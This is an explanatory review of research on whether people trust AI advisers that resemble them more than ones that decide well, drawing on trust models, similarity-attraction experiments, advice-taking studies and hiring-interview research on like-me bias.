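# Whether people trust AI systems that resemble them more than AI systems that decide well

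## What trust, resemblance and good decisions mean here

People tend to like others who share their opinions, tastes and habits, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect, and they often trust such people more. This pattern used to matter mainly for friendship, hiring and the choice of human advisers. It now matters for software too, because people ask AI systems about jobs, illnesses and quarrels, and some let these systems draft their messages or screen job candidates. Developers can also tune a system to a user's opinions or style. A person may therefore trust an AI system because it resembles them, because it decides well, or for both reasons.

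An agreeable AI adviser does no harm if it shares its user's outlook and is usually right, but one that shares the user's mistakes may be just as pleasant to consult and will barely improve the user's decisions. To separate these cases, this section defines three terms. The trustor is the person who decides whether to trust, follow or delegate to an AI system. Resemblance is likeness between the system and that particular trustor. Decision quality is how good the system's decisions are by some standard other than the trustor's agreement, such as accuracy, outcomes, or the verdict of experts who do not know whose decision they are grading.

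### Trust ratings, reliance and delegation

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. The trustor takes a risk only when acting on this willingness, as when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account. Mayer and his colleagues therefore wanted to measure the two separately, using a survey for willingness and observed behaviour for risk taking.

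Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, applied the distinction to machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort.

Researchers can measure trust in an AI adviser in three ways. A trust rating is the level of trust that the trustor reports on a questionnaire. Reliance is what the trustor does with the advice, mainly whether they change their own answer to match it. Reliance is easiest to see in a conflict case, where the trustor's first answer differs from the AI's. Delegation is handing the decision over to the AI entirely.

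*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that how people rate an assistant can differ widely from how they act on its advice. In the experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them in a chat with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has since been withdrawn. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had first answered, and 61% of the group switched to its answer. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

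Two details weaken the contrast. Each student felt especially unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students also gave a higher rating to the assistant they followed more. They rated an assistant that had always been right 4.1 and followed it 95% of the time, and rated one that had been right half the time 3.9 and followed it 80% of the time. The ratings were still a poor guide to how often students would follow a bad assistant.

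Other studies also suggest that people may rely on AI they don't fully trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies on risky decisions, found that when people report less trust in AI, their reliance on it does not consistently fall by a similar amount.

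Delegating to an AI also differs from taking its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, then asked which of the three, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. People answered "none of them" 12% of the time when asked which to consult, and 38% of the time when asked which to let act on their behalf in the same six tasks. The figure was 27% for drafting a reply to a friend, but that question used a different set of situations. The choices were hypothetical, but the pattern is what Mayer and colleagues' model would predict. In that model, a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and letting a chatbot send an apology is riskier than hearing its opinion of one.

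Definitions of delegation vary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts accepting an AI's answer without revision as delegation. A narrower sense, handing over a whole task, is more useful here because a system given a whole task may also plan and carry out actions, as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out. Someone who only takes advice can still examine it and reject it.

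None of the three measures shows whether the trust was deserved. To judge that, researchers look at appropriate reliance, which means following an AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They warn that one person might highly trust a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice, while another may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. They also note that counting how often person and machine agree is not enough, because the count does not separate cases in which the advice changed the person's mind from those in which they would have given the same answer anyway.

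### Ability, benevolence and integrity

What makes an adviser worth trusting? Mayer and colleagues sorted the many answers in earlier research under three headings. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the other adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. (Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, they remark, has much the same list for public speakers.)

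Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. If a mentor has great ability and integrity but no particular attachment to the employee, the employee would be unwise to confess mistakes to them. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works could seriously harm the employee's career. A perceived lack of ability, integrity or goodwill can undermine trust. Ability also depends on the task, so the question "Do you trust them?" has to specify what they are being trusted to do.

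Resemblance affects the three grounds for trust unequally. It is almost part of the definition of integrity, because the trustor has to accept the other party's principles, and people mostly accept principles close to their own. It also affects perceived benevolence. Mayer and his colleagues expected an employee to see a new supervisor as more benevolent after finding that they had similar attitudes and preferences, though the supervisor may not in fact be benevolent. Resemblance has no comparable link to ability, since a patient who shares a surgeon's politics learns nothing from that about the surgeon's skill. Agreement on answers is a harder case, because under some conditions it is evidence about accuracy.

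The scheme needs care when the adviser is a machine, because Mayer and his co-authors wrote about people in organisations and confined trust to parties whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. On their account, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Whether an AI system wants anything is disputed. Lee and See avoid this problem by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be an automated system, will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Benevolence then means that the system in fact works towards the trustor's aims rather than, say, maximising the time they spend with the product.

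### Six kinds of resemblance

Researchers have called an AI system "similar" to its user on quite different grounds, and it helps to keep six of them apart.

- Manner: a user with a forceful way of talking gets software that writes "You should definitely do this", where a more tentative user would get "Perhaps you should do this". Lee and See cite this contrast from early work on computer personalities.
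- Personality: an extrovert chats with an assistant prompted to behave like an extrovert, as in an experiment by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*.
- Opinions: someone who thinks space exploration is worth the money talks to an assistant that argues for it, which is another of the conditions that Eder and colleagues set up.
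- Values: someone who puts care for friends above achievement gets advice that argues from care for friends.
- Decisions: the adviser recommends the option that the trustor would have chosen, for whatever reason.
- Errors: the adviser goes wrong on the cases that people also find hard. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared decision aids of this kind with aids whose mistakes were unlike human ones.

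These kinds of resemblance overlap in practice, and manner is often personality expressed in prose. But a system can resemble a user in one way and not another, and Park and colleagues deliberately separated values from decisions. In one of their dilemmas, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Suppose the user ranks caring for others above achievement. One chatbot recommends the party because being there shows care, which matches both the user's values and the decision those values favour. A second matches only the decision, recommending the party because turning up demonstrates competence and strengthens one's reputation. A third matches only the values, recommending staying home because a good friend does not overextend themselves. An experiment that finds an effect for one kind of resemblance does not show that the others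 have the same effect.

### Decisions with a right answer and decisions without one

Resemblance in errors presupposes that somebody can say what an error is. For the physics questions that Jones and colleagues used, that is easy. For whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, another of the dilemmas in Park's study, it is not. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 framework for handing tasks to AI agents, treats this as a matter of degree, and lists among the features of a task *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026)

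 considers the extent to which success is a matter of preference or of objective fact.

Decisions on which competent experts disagree fall between the two. DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave the example of two seasoned military leaders making different tactical decisions in the same scenario. DARPA (2023) described difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists, and was particularly interested in medical triage. Defence Connect, a trade outlet, quoted the programme's manager, Matt Turek, as saying that the usual ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right outcome, which they do not in these cases. Alignment scores, which measure how closely an AI's decisions match those of one particular trustor, are used for such decisions.

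When a question has a right answer, an adviser's resemblance to the trustor cannot make its answer any better. At most, resemblance helps predict whether the answer is right, and anyone who knows the right answers can check how well it does. When competent experts disagree because their priorities differ, a trustor has some reason to want an adviser who shares their priorities, and resemblance in values may be part of what makes a decision good for that person. But an option that no competent expert would choose is still bad, however well it matches the trustor's priorities. Most hard decisions also involve factual questions. Even if there is no right answer about which of two patients to treat first, there is one about how long each can wait for surgery. If quality were measured by agreement with the trustor, trusting resemblance and trusting good decisions would be the same thing by definition,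 and no experiment could separate them.

### Advisers A and B

In an invented example, a trustor answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 140 (70%) right. Two advisers answer the same questions.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adviser and trustor both right | 130 | 119 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 9 |
| Only the trustor right | 10 | 21 |
| Only the adviser right | 10 | 51 |
| Adviser's accuracy | 70% | 85% |
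| Agreement with the trustor | 90% | 64% |

Adviser A agrees with the trustor on 180 questions, and the other adviser agrees on 128. About four fifths of the difference comes from shared mistakes, of which Adviser A has 50 and the other adviser has 9. Their numbers of shared correct answers are similar, at 130 and 119.

A trustor who adopted every answer from A would get 140 right, the same number as without help. Adopting every answer from B would give 170. The difference comes from the cases where the trustor and the system disagree. A disagrees 20 times and is right in 10 of them, while B disagrees 72 times and is right in 51. A trustor who always knew when to give way would get 150 right with A and 191 with B.

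A trustor who doesn't know the correct answers sees only that A nearly always agrees with them and that B disagrees on more than a third of the questions. Which adviser would they pick?

Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested something close to this choice. Their participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with the difficulty adjusted so that they were right about 71% of the time. One computer-generated adviser was right on 80% of trials and agreed with the participant on 62.6%. The other agreed on 80% and was right on 62.6%, making it less accurate than the participants themselves. After some practice with each adviser, and without learning the correct answers, participants chose the agreeing adviser 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Individual choices varied widely, with some people always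 choosing the accurate adviser and some always the agreeing one. In a second task, estimating the dates of historical events, participants without feedback picked the agreeing adviser 51% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had seen the correct dates while getting to know the advisers.

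## Why people like and trust others who resemble them

Some people in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiment always chose the adviser who agreed with them. Social psychologists have studied people's attraction to those who agree with them since the early 1960s, mainly by asking people to judge other people. Most of this research measured liking rather than trust, and most of it looked at similarity in opinions.

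### Byrne's bogus strangers

The American psychologist Donn Byrne introduced the standard experiment in 1961. Good and Nelson describe how it usually runs in *Effects of person-group and intragroup attitude similarity on perceived group attractiveness*. A student fills in a questionnaire on various topics. At a later session, the student receives the same questionnaire, apparently completed by a stranger. The experimenter has actually filled it in to match the student's answers on a chosen share of the items.

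The experimenter presents the task as a test of how accurately people judge others from a few of their opinions, and asks the student to rate the stranger's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. The student also rates, on two 7-point scales, how much they would like the stranger and how much they would want the stranger as a work partner. The sum of these two ratings, from 2 to 14, measures liking.

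Because the experimenter decides how much the stranger agrees with the student, a difference in liking can't come from a shared background or an earlier meeting. The drawback is that the student knows almost nothing else about the stranger.

In 1965 Byrne and Nelson varied the number of shared opinions separately from the proportion, and found that only the proportion mattered. People like a stranger who shares six of their eight opinions about as much as one who shares twelve of sixteen. The relation was close to a straight line:

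liking = 6.62 + 5.44 × (proportion of opinions shared)

On this line, a stranger who disagrees about everything scores 6.6, one who agrees about half scores 9.3, and one who agrees about everything scores 12.1. A former student recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne* that Byrne always asked how well the equation fitted each new set of data.

Byrne's line fitted Good and Nelson's data rather well. They gave 168 students the questionnaires of three strangers who were supposedly going to form a discussion group. As the share of the strangers' opinions that matched the student's rose from a quarter to three quarters, average liking for the group rose from about 7.2 to 9.9. That slope is almost exactly Byrne's, though the groups all scored somewhat lower than his line predicts for a single stranger.

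### After people have met

It is less clear whether the effect holds outside such experiments. In *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008) pooled 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. They distinguished actual similarity (how much two people have in common) from perceived similarity (how much a person thinks they have in common with the other). The correlation with liking was 0.47 for actual similarity and 0.39 for perceived similarity. Both are large by the standards of psychology. A correlation of 0.47 means that similarity statistically accounts for about 22% of the variation in liking.

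Actual similarity had its largest effect when the two people never interacted, as with Byrne's strangers. The effect was significantly smaller after even a brief interaction, and it was not statistically significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity, however, predicted liking at every stage.

One likely reason similarity matters less between people who already know each other is that they know much more about each other than a list of opinions. Another is that friends and couples have already chosen each other, perhaps partly for what they share. If few pairs are very different, similarity can't explain much of why some get on better than others.

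Perceived similarity may last because liking someone makes them seem more similar. In *Exposure Effects in Person Perception*, Moreland and Zajonc showed people photographs of faces, some more often than others. People rated the familiar faces as more likeable and more similar to themselves, and familiarity increased perceived similarity mainly by increasing liking. Trust can have the same effect. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) found that people saw a partner's face as more like their own after the partner had behaved in a trustworthy way in an economic exchange. So when people say that an adviser thinks as they do, their trust may have caused that belief rather than resulted from it.

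### Four explanations of the effect

Byrne's explanation was that agreement is rewarding. People want to understand the world correctly, and it reassures them when someone else sees it the same way. They then associate that pleasant feeling with the person who agreed. If this is right, agreement should work like other rewards, and there is evidence that it does. According to *Performance changes in human conditioning as a function of shifts*, researchers had changed how often people gave a particular response by following it with statements that agreed or disagreed with their opinions. Byrne's explanation does not directly predict that people will think a like-minded person more competent, but they might if the pleasant feeling influences their other judgements of that person.

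The main rival to this account is the information processing perspective, as Montoya and Horton (2013) call it in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*. People generally think their own opinions are sensible, so they take a stranger's agreement as some evidence that the stranger is sensible too. Icek Ajzen argued in 1974 that similarity itself does not cause liking. In his view, people like the stranger because they have learned something good about them, and what people regard as good just happens to be, for the most part, what they believe themselves.

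This second account does predict higher perceived competence, and Byrne's first experiment supported this prediction. Students rated strangers who agreed with them as more intelligent and better informed, as well as more moral and better adjusted. In a later experiment, observers watched a person work through a task and supposedly receive electric shocks for wrong answers. Observers who believed the person shared their attitudes rated the performance more favourably, although it was identical for every observer.

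That result is harder to defend than the first, because the observers could see the performance itself. The student in Byrne's experiment had no better evidence than the stranger's opinions, and if someone is usually right about current events, a stranger who agrees with them is probably well informed. An employer makes the same mistake as the observers if they watch a candidate do a test task and mark it generously because the two have similar opinions.

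Good and Nelson's experiment shows that people do not always expect a group to work better when its members share their opinions. Besides liking, the students rated how productive and efficient a discussion group would be, its morale, and its members' sense of belonging, for a combined score between 4 and 28. Groups that shared a quarter of the student's opinions averaged 17.9 and groups that shared three quarters averaged 19.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students gave higher ratings to groups whose members agreed more with one another. The average was about 16.9 when members shared half their opinions and 20.3 when they shared 83%.

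So students could like a group more without expecting it to work much better. This is only weak evidence about perceived ability, since half of the combined score concerns morale and belonging, and harmony among members is an obvious clue to both. But it suggests that people rely less on resemblance to themselves when they have a more relevant clue.

A third possibility is that people expect those who share their opinions to like them, and so like them in return. Singh, in *Reinforcement, affect, and interpersonal attraction*, asked 30 people to read about four invented strangers. The strangers shared either all of the reader's attitudes or none of them, and had judged the reader either favourably or unfavourably. The stranger's judgement affected readers' feelings and their attraction to the stranger more than shared attitudes did. The effect of being liked is evidently large enough to explain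 much of the attraction to people who agree with us. But the experiment does not show that agreement works by making people expect to be liked, because readers already knew what the stranger thought of them. If it does work that way, people should think that those who resemble them have more goodwill, but not more ability.

Milton Rosenbaum argued in 1986 that psychologists should have focused on disagreement rather than agreement. Byrne's experiments compared more agreement with less, so they couldn't show whether agreement raises liking or disagreement lowers it. Rosenbaum added a group of people who learned nothing about the stranger's attitudes. They liked the stranger about as much as people who had read attitudes similar to their own, which suggested that disagreement lowers liking but agreement doesn't raise it.

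Byrne and his colleagues replied that knowing nothing about a stranger is not a neutral condition, because people tend to assume that strangers agree with them. If only disagreement matters, people should like a stranger who disagrees with them on four issues equally whether the stranger agrees with them on four others or twelve. Smeaton, Byrne and Murnen tested the hypothesis more directly in 1989 by adding agreements while holding the number of disagreements fixed, and liking rose. This rules out the pure form of Rosenbaum's hypothesis, but not a weaker form in which both matter and disagreement matters more, perhaps because people take agreement for granted and notice its absence. Rosenbaum's argument was about liking and doesn't directly imply anything about competence.

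These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true. More than forty years after Byrne's main book on the subject, his former student described the mechanisms as still open to debate. The mechanism matters for trust in an adviser, because resemblance directly raises people's opinion of the adviser's ability only if they infer good sense from agreement. Reward and expected liking more naturally lead people to enjoy consulting the adviser and to believe the adviser is on their side.

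### Trusting a face like one's own

Trusting someone involves a risk that liking them does not. In 2002, Lisa DeBruine, then a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, tested whether resemblance affects decisions about money. She used resemblance in looks, which she could vary without participants noticing.

McMaster University's *Facing the truth* describes an experiment in which participants saw a partner's face on a screen in each round and could either split a few dollars equally or let the partner divide a larger sum. Trusting the partner could pay more, but only if the partner was fair. For half of the 16 partners, DeBruine blended a stranger's face with the participant's own, and for the other half she blended the faces of two strangers. The 24 participants trusted lookalike partners more than two-thirds of the time, and the others about half the time. Another 24 students,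 whose own faces were not used in the blends, saw the same images and trusted both sets equally.

DeBruine ran a second experiment to test whether familiarity explained this, since people see their own faces every day. It used faces blended from those of celebrities, and people placed no extra trust in them.

Participants also played the other role, in which they divided the money, and were as likely to take advantage of a partner who looked like them as of anyone else. Players who trusted a lookalike were therefore expecting a kindness that players did not show to lookalikes. DeBruine linked the extra trust to kin selection, the evolutionary idea that animals favour relatives. The samples were small, though, and later research on whether people help those who look like them has been inconsistent.

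DeBruine's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* (University of Aberdeen, 2005) reports an experiment in which students compared faces, some of which contained traces of their own. None of the students realised this. They tended to find the faces that resembled them more trustworthy, but were less likely to choose them for a short-term relationship. Trust in people who resemble us is therefore not just a by-product of finding them more appealing in general.

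### Shared values and public institutions

Competence matters little in a trust game, because anyone can divide a few dollars. It matters more when people have to trust an institution. People who live near a nuclear waste storage site, for example, need the agency in charge to be both well-meaning and technically capable, and few of them can check its engineering.

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people in this position trust an institution if it seems to share their values. To measure this perceived similarity, they asked people whether an agency shared their values and goals, supported their views, thought like them and acted as they would. In two studies of a nuclear waste agency, published in 1999, the answers had correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 with trust in the agency. These correlations are very high, but the same people rated both similarity and trust,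 and the similarity was perceived rather than actual. Someone who already trusted the agency would probably have credited it with good values.

Michael Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher built this idea into a model in which people follow advice about risks because they trust the adviser's motives and because they trust the adviser's competence. Trust in motives depends on shared values, and trust in competence depends on past performance. Motives roughly correspond to benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' scheme, and competence corresponds to ability.

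In the model, trust in an adviser's motives can also affect trust in the adviser's competence, since people may judge mistakes less harshly if they approve of the motives. In a 2003 survey about electromagnetic fields, Siegrist and his colleagues found that past performance was only weakly linked to trust in competence, while trust in motives affected trust in competence directly. They suspected that respondents knew too little about the subject to judge anyone's record and so relied on motives instead.

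Earle and Siegrist tested this in 2006 by comparing a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. For the familiar risk, past performance was more strongly linked to trust in competence, as they expected. For the unfamiliar risk, the earlier pattern did not quite recur, because the weak link was now between trust in competence and willingness to cooperate. It is plausible that people rely on shared values when they can't assess performance, but these surveys support that idea only in part.

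### An experiment on motives and competence

All this evidence on institutions came from questionnaires. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports an experiment that varied the two grounds for trust separately and looked at what people did as well as what they said.

A group of 152 students at University College London estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining, travelling by motorbike and taking ecstasy. Each student had advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. The more accurate adviser's figures varied around the true risk with a standard deviation of 5% of the true value, while the other's had a standard deviation of 20%. For the first 16 activities, the students saw the true figure after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was better. For the next 16, they had no feedback.

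The students saw a photograph of a representative of each adviser, with a short text giving the representative's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", which the students had already answered. One representative had given the same answers as the student to all five, and the other had given the opposite answers. The accurate adviser shared the values of half of the students, and the inaccurate adviser shared the values of the other half. In the photographs, one representative matched the student's sex and age group and the other matched neither.

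The researchers measured trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal trust in both advisers and higher numbers mean more trust in the accurate one. They calculated one score from the students' trust ratings and another from their reliance, or how close the students' estimates were to each adviser's.

| More accurate adviser | Trust ratings | Reliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
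| Consumer organisation | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The students therefore learned which adviser was better, though they gave it only modestly more weight. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, average trust in the accurate adviser was about 0.61 when it shared the student's values and about 0.55 when the inaccurate adviser did. Shared values affected trust perhaps a third to a half as much as accuracy did, and on average students still trusted the accurate adviser more even when the inaccurate one shared their values. The ratio would surely change if the gap in accuracy were smaller or if the students cared more about the values in question.

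The effect of shared values on trust probably did not help the students. Whether a representative values money or sociability has no obvious bearing on how many people die while canoeing, and the study was designed so that each adviser was equally likely to share a student's values whether or not it was accurate. Matching sex and age also raised trust, but by somewhat less.

Twyman and colleagues found no sign that students overlooked the errors of an adviser who shared their values. Accuracy increased trust by about the same amount whether or not values matched, so the effects of accuracy and shared values seemed to be additive. With 152 people in eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest interaction. Students also had unusually good evidence about performance, because they saw the right answer 16 times in a row. Respondents in the survey on electromagnetic fields, who seem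 to have judged competence by motives, had no comparable evidence.

In the same experiment, perceived shared values correlated with trust ratings at 0.25 and 0.30, more weakly than in the nuclear waste studies. The difference between the good and poor advisers was larger in reliance than in ratings, possibly because reliance was measured over 16 estimates, while the ratings came from five questions that students answered afterwards from memory. Shared values, however, affected ratings and reliance to a similar degree. Students rated the like-minded adviser more highly and also moved their estimates further towards its figures.

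## What hiring research shows about like-me bias

The students who took advice on risks from two organisations could check each adviser against the true figure sixteen times. Employers, by contrast, usually choose between applicants before seeing any of them do the job, often after an interview of about half an hour, and they seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done. Job interviews, which psychologists have studied for decades, are therefore a good place to look for the effects of resemblance when there is little evidence of performance.

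Like-me bias is an evaluator's tendency to rate candidates higher for resembling the evaluator, beyond what the job justifies. Some similarities are relevant to the job, so an engineer who prefers another engineer for an engineering post may be right.

### Race and gender

Rand and Wexley published an early demonstration of like-me bias in 1975. According to *Personal characteristics in performance* (2008), 160 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and watched a job applicant answer twelve questions in a videotaped interview. Racial similarity between student and applicant affected the ratings. In *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (2010), McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion class the effect as medium-sized, which usually means at least half a standard deviation.

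Later studies mostly found less bias. McCarthy and colleagues list sixteen studies published up to 2007, including Rand and Wexley's. Ten tested gender similarity, and nine of those found no significant effect. Two of the nine are by Graves and Powell, who studied 476 and 680 students in real campus interviews with recruiters. Eight tested racial similarity, and five of those found an effect, small in three cases and medium in two. Both medium effects came from fairly small samples, one made up of the students in Rand and Wexley's study and the other of 153 police officers applying for promotion.

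The largest of the sixteen, *An investigation of race and sex similarity effects in interviews* (Sacco, Scheu and colleagues, 2003), analysed college recruiting interviews with 12,203 applicants and 708 interviewers. It found no similarity effect when it used multilevel models, which account for one interviewer rating many applicants. Two older methods that treat those ratings as independent gave different results on the same data. Such methods can mistake the habits of a few interviewers for a general preference.

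McCarthy and colleagues' own data show how much the method can matter. At a US government agency, 207 interviewers working in pairs questioned 19,931 applicants for professional posts and scored them on 7-point scales. In the part of the interview about education and experience, Black applicants averaged 5.57 with Black interviewers and 5.31 with White ones, while White applicants averaged 5.14 with both. After allowing for who rated whom, the researchers estimated the apparent preference at 0.04 points, which they could not distinguish from zero, compared with about a quarter of a point in the raw averages. Presumably the Black applicants who met a Black interviewer also tended to score well with the other interviewer. The researchers found no similarity effect for gender or for any pair of racial groups, although the sample was big enough to reveal very small ones.

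Race and gender are weak clues to whether two people think alike, so these results don't rule out bias based on other kinds of resemblance. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, points out that values and experience vary a good deal within any demographic group. She also cites Graves and Powell for the view that perceived similarity matters more than actual similarity in hiring decisions. However, liking an applicant can also make them seem more similar.

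Shared demographics may also affect job offers through several intermediate steps. In *Fit perceptions in the employment interview*, García, Posthuma and Colella (2008) hypothesised that actual similarity affects an interviewer's sense of an applicant's fit only indirectly, and they examined the roles of liking and expectations. Effects shrink quickly over several steps. Suppose actual similarity affects liking, liking affects perceived fit, and perceived fit affects the recommendation, each with a standardised strength of 0.4. The effect of actual similarity on the recommendation is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06, which is too small for most studies to detect.

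### Hiring for cultural match

Rivera looked at shared hobbies, experiences and styles of self-presentation. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and she spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department.

These firms told their interviewers to assess "fit", and more than half of the people Rivera spoke to ranked it as their top criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. They used "fit" mostly to mean how applicants spent their free time. Rivera showed some of them invented CVs, one of which listed lacrosse, squash and crew. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as "scrappy" turned that candidate down because of the sports, and a manager at a grander investment bank picked him for the same reason.

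Interviewers often used themselves as the measure of fit. About four fifths applied some version of an airport test, asking themselves whether they would want to be stranded at an airport with the applicant. One lawyer compared the process to a date.

Resemblance also influenced what interviewers counted as ability. A head of recruiting told Rivera, "You are basically hiring yourself." One interviewer, a former college athlete, ranked two athletes above candidates from more prestigious universities who had higher grades and relevant work experience. A consulting director thought colleagues wanted to hire people who shared their own strengths, such as quick arithmetic or intuition.

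Some of this was reasonable. One banker knew from his own time at Yale that a candidate's odd-sounding degree was among the university's hardest, so their shared background gave him information that other interviewers lacked. But rapport could stop an interviewer from collecting information. Another banker admitted that he skipped the numerical questions when he was getting on very well with a candidate, because he didn't want to see them struggle.

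Resemblance mattered much more in Rivera's firms than in McCarthy and colleagues' government agency, partly because Rivera's interviewers favoured shared hobbies, while the agency study looked at shared race and sex. The firm that Rivera observed hired women and ethnic minorities at higher rates than men and white applicants, so interviewers who favour people with their own hobbies don't necessarily favour their own race or sex. Her interviewers also had little training and could largely choose what to ask, whereas the agency trained its interviewers for two days and gave them set questions. Nearly all of the applicants to Rivera's firms had already passed a screen for grades and university, which left interviewers more room to choose the people they liked.

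The evidence differs too. Rivera could not sit in on the interviews and relied largely on what evaluators told her about their reasons. She shows convincingly that they used resemblance to judge candidates, often deliberately, but her data can't be used to measure how much it affected their evaluations.

### How well interviews predict performance

To call a hiring preference a bias, one has to know which preferences the job justifies. Psychologists judge a selection method mainly by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' selection scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

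In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask and how to weigh the answers, while a structured interview follows rules the employer set in advance. For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of structured interviews at 0.51 and unstructured interviews at 0.38. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that these and many similar figures were too high.

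Their argument concerns the correction for range restriction. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, and if they hired those with the best interview scores, those scores cover a narrow range. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards to estimate what it would have been among all applicants. If an employer hires the top half on a test, for example, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the observed correlation by about 67%.

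But roughly 80% of the studies in these summaries tested current employees whom the employer had chosen by some other method. That narrows the range of scores on the new test only as far as the two methods overlap. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the proper correction for these studies is usually below 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction from studies of applicants to all studies. Sackett and his colleagues admit that they did this themselves and taught it to their students.

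*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) gives the revised figures below, with an indication of how much validity varies between settings.

| Type of interview | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Revised estimate | Level exceeded in about 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Suppose an employer hires the half of applicants who score above average in the interview, and that scores and performance are both normally distributed. With a validity of 0.42, about 64 of every 100 people hired would perform better than the average applicant. With a validity of 0.19, about 56 would, compared with 50 if the employer chose by coin toss. On the revised figures, an unstructured interview is only a little better than chance at this task, and in some settings it is no better.

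Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the revision's grounds for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. Ones and Viswesvaran also object, and Sackett and his colleagues call their critique particularly strong in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*. Both sets of critics reject the premise that corrections from studies of applicants can't be assumed to suit studies of current employees. In the reply, Sackett and his colleagues use the standard correction formulas to defend that premise.

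If the critics are right, both kinds of interview predict performance better than the table suggests, but structured interviews very probably still predict it better than unstructured ones. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, count twelve earlier meta-analyses that favour them. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It is 0.23 in the revised figures and 0.13 in Schmidt and Hunter's, and Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite an estimate from 1994 that implies 0.11.

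Hiring studies often measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may favour people who resemble them, as interviewers do. McCarthy and colleagues cite studies in which the effect of demographic similarity on performance ratings ranges from nil to moderate. If interviewers and supervisors have the same preferences, a biased interview will look more valid than it is.

### What structure changes

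Levashina and colleagues describe fifteen components of interview structure. In 104 interviews described in research between 1997 and 2010, the average was about six components. About three quarters of the interviews asked every applicant the same questions, and two thirds used anchored rating scales, which describe what a poor, middling or good answer looks like. Fewer than half used several interviewers, 19% required detailed notes, and 11% combined the ratings by a formula rather than by judgement.

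These rules could limit like-me bias. An interviewer with a fixed list of questions can't skip the numerical ones for a candidate who resembles them. With an anchored scale, the interviewer compares each answer with a written description, and has less reason to ask whether they would have given the same answer. An interviewer who has to justify a score to a colleague has a motive to look for evidence, and a colleague with different tastes will dilute any remaining favouritism.

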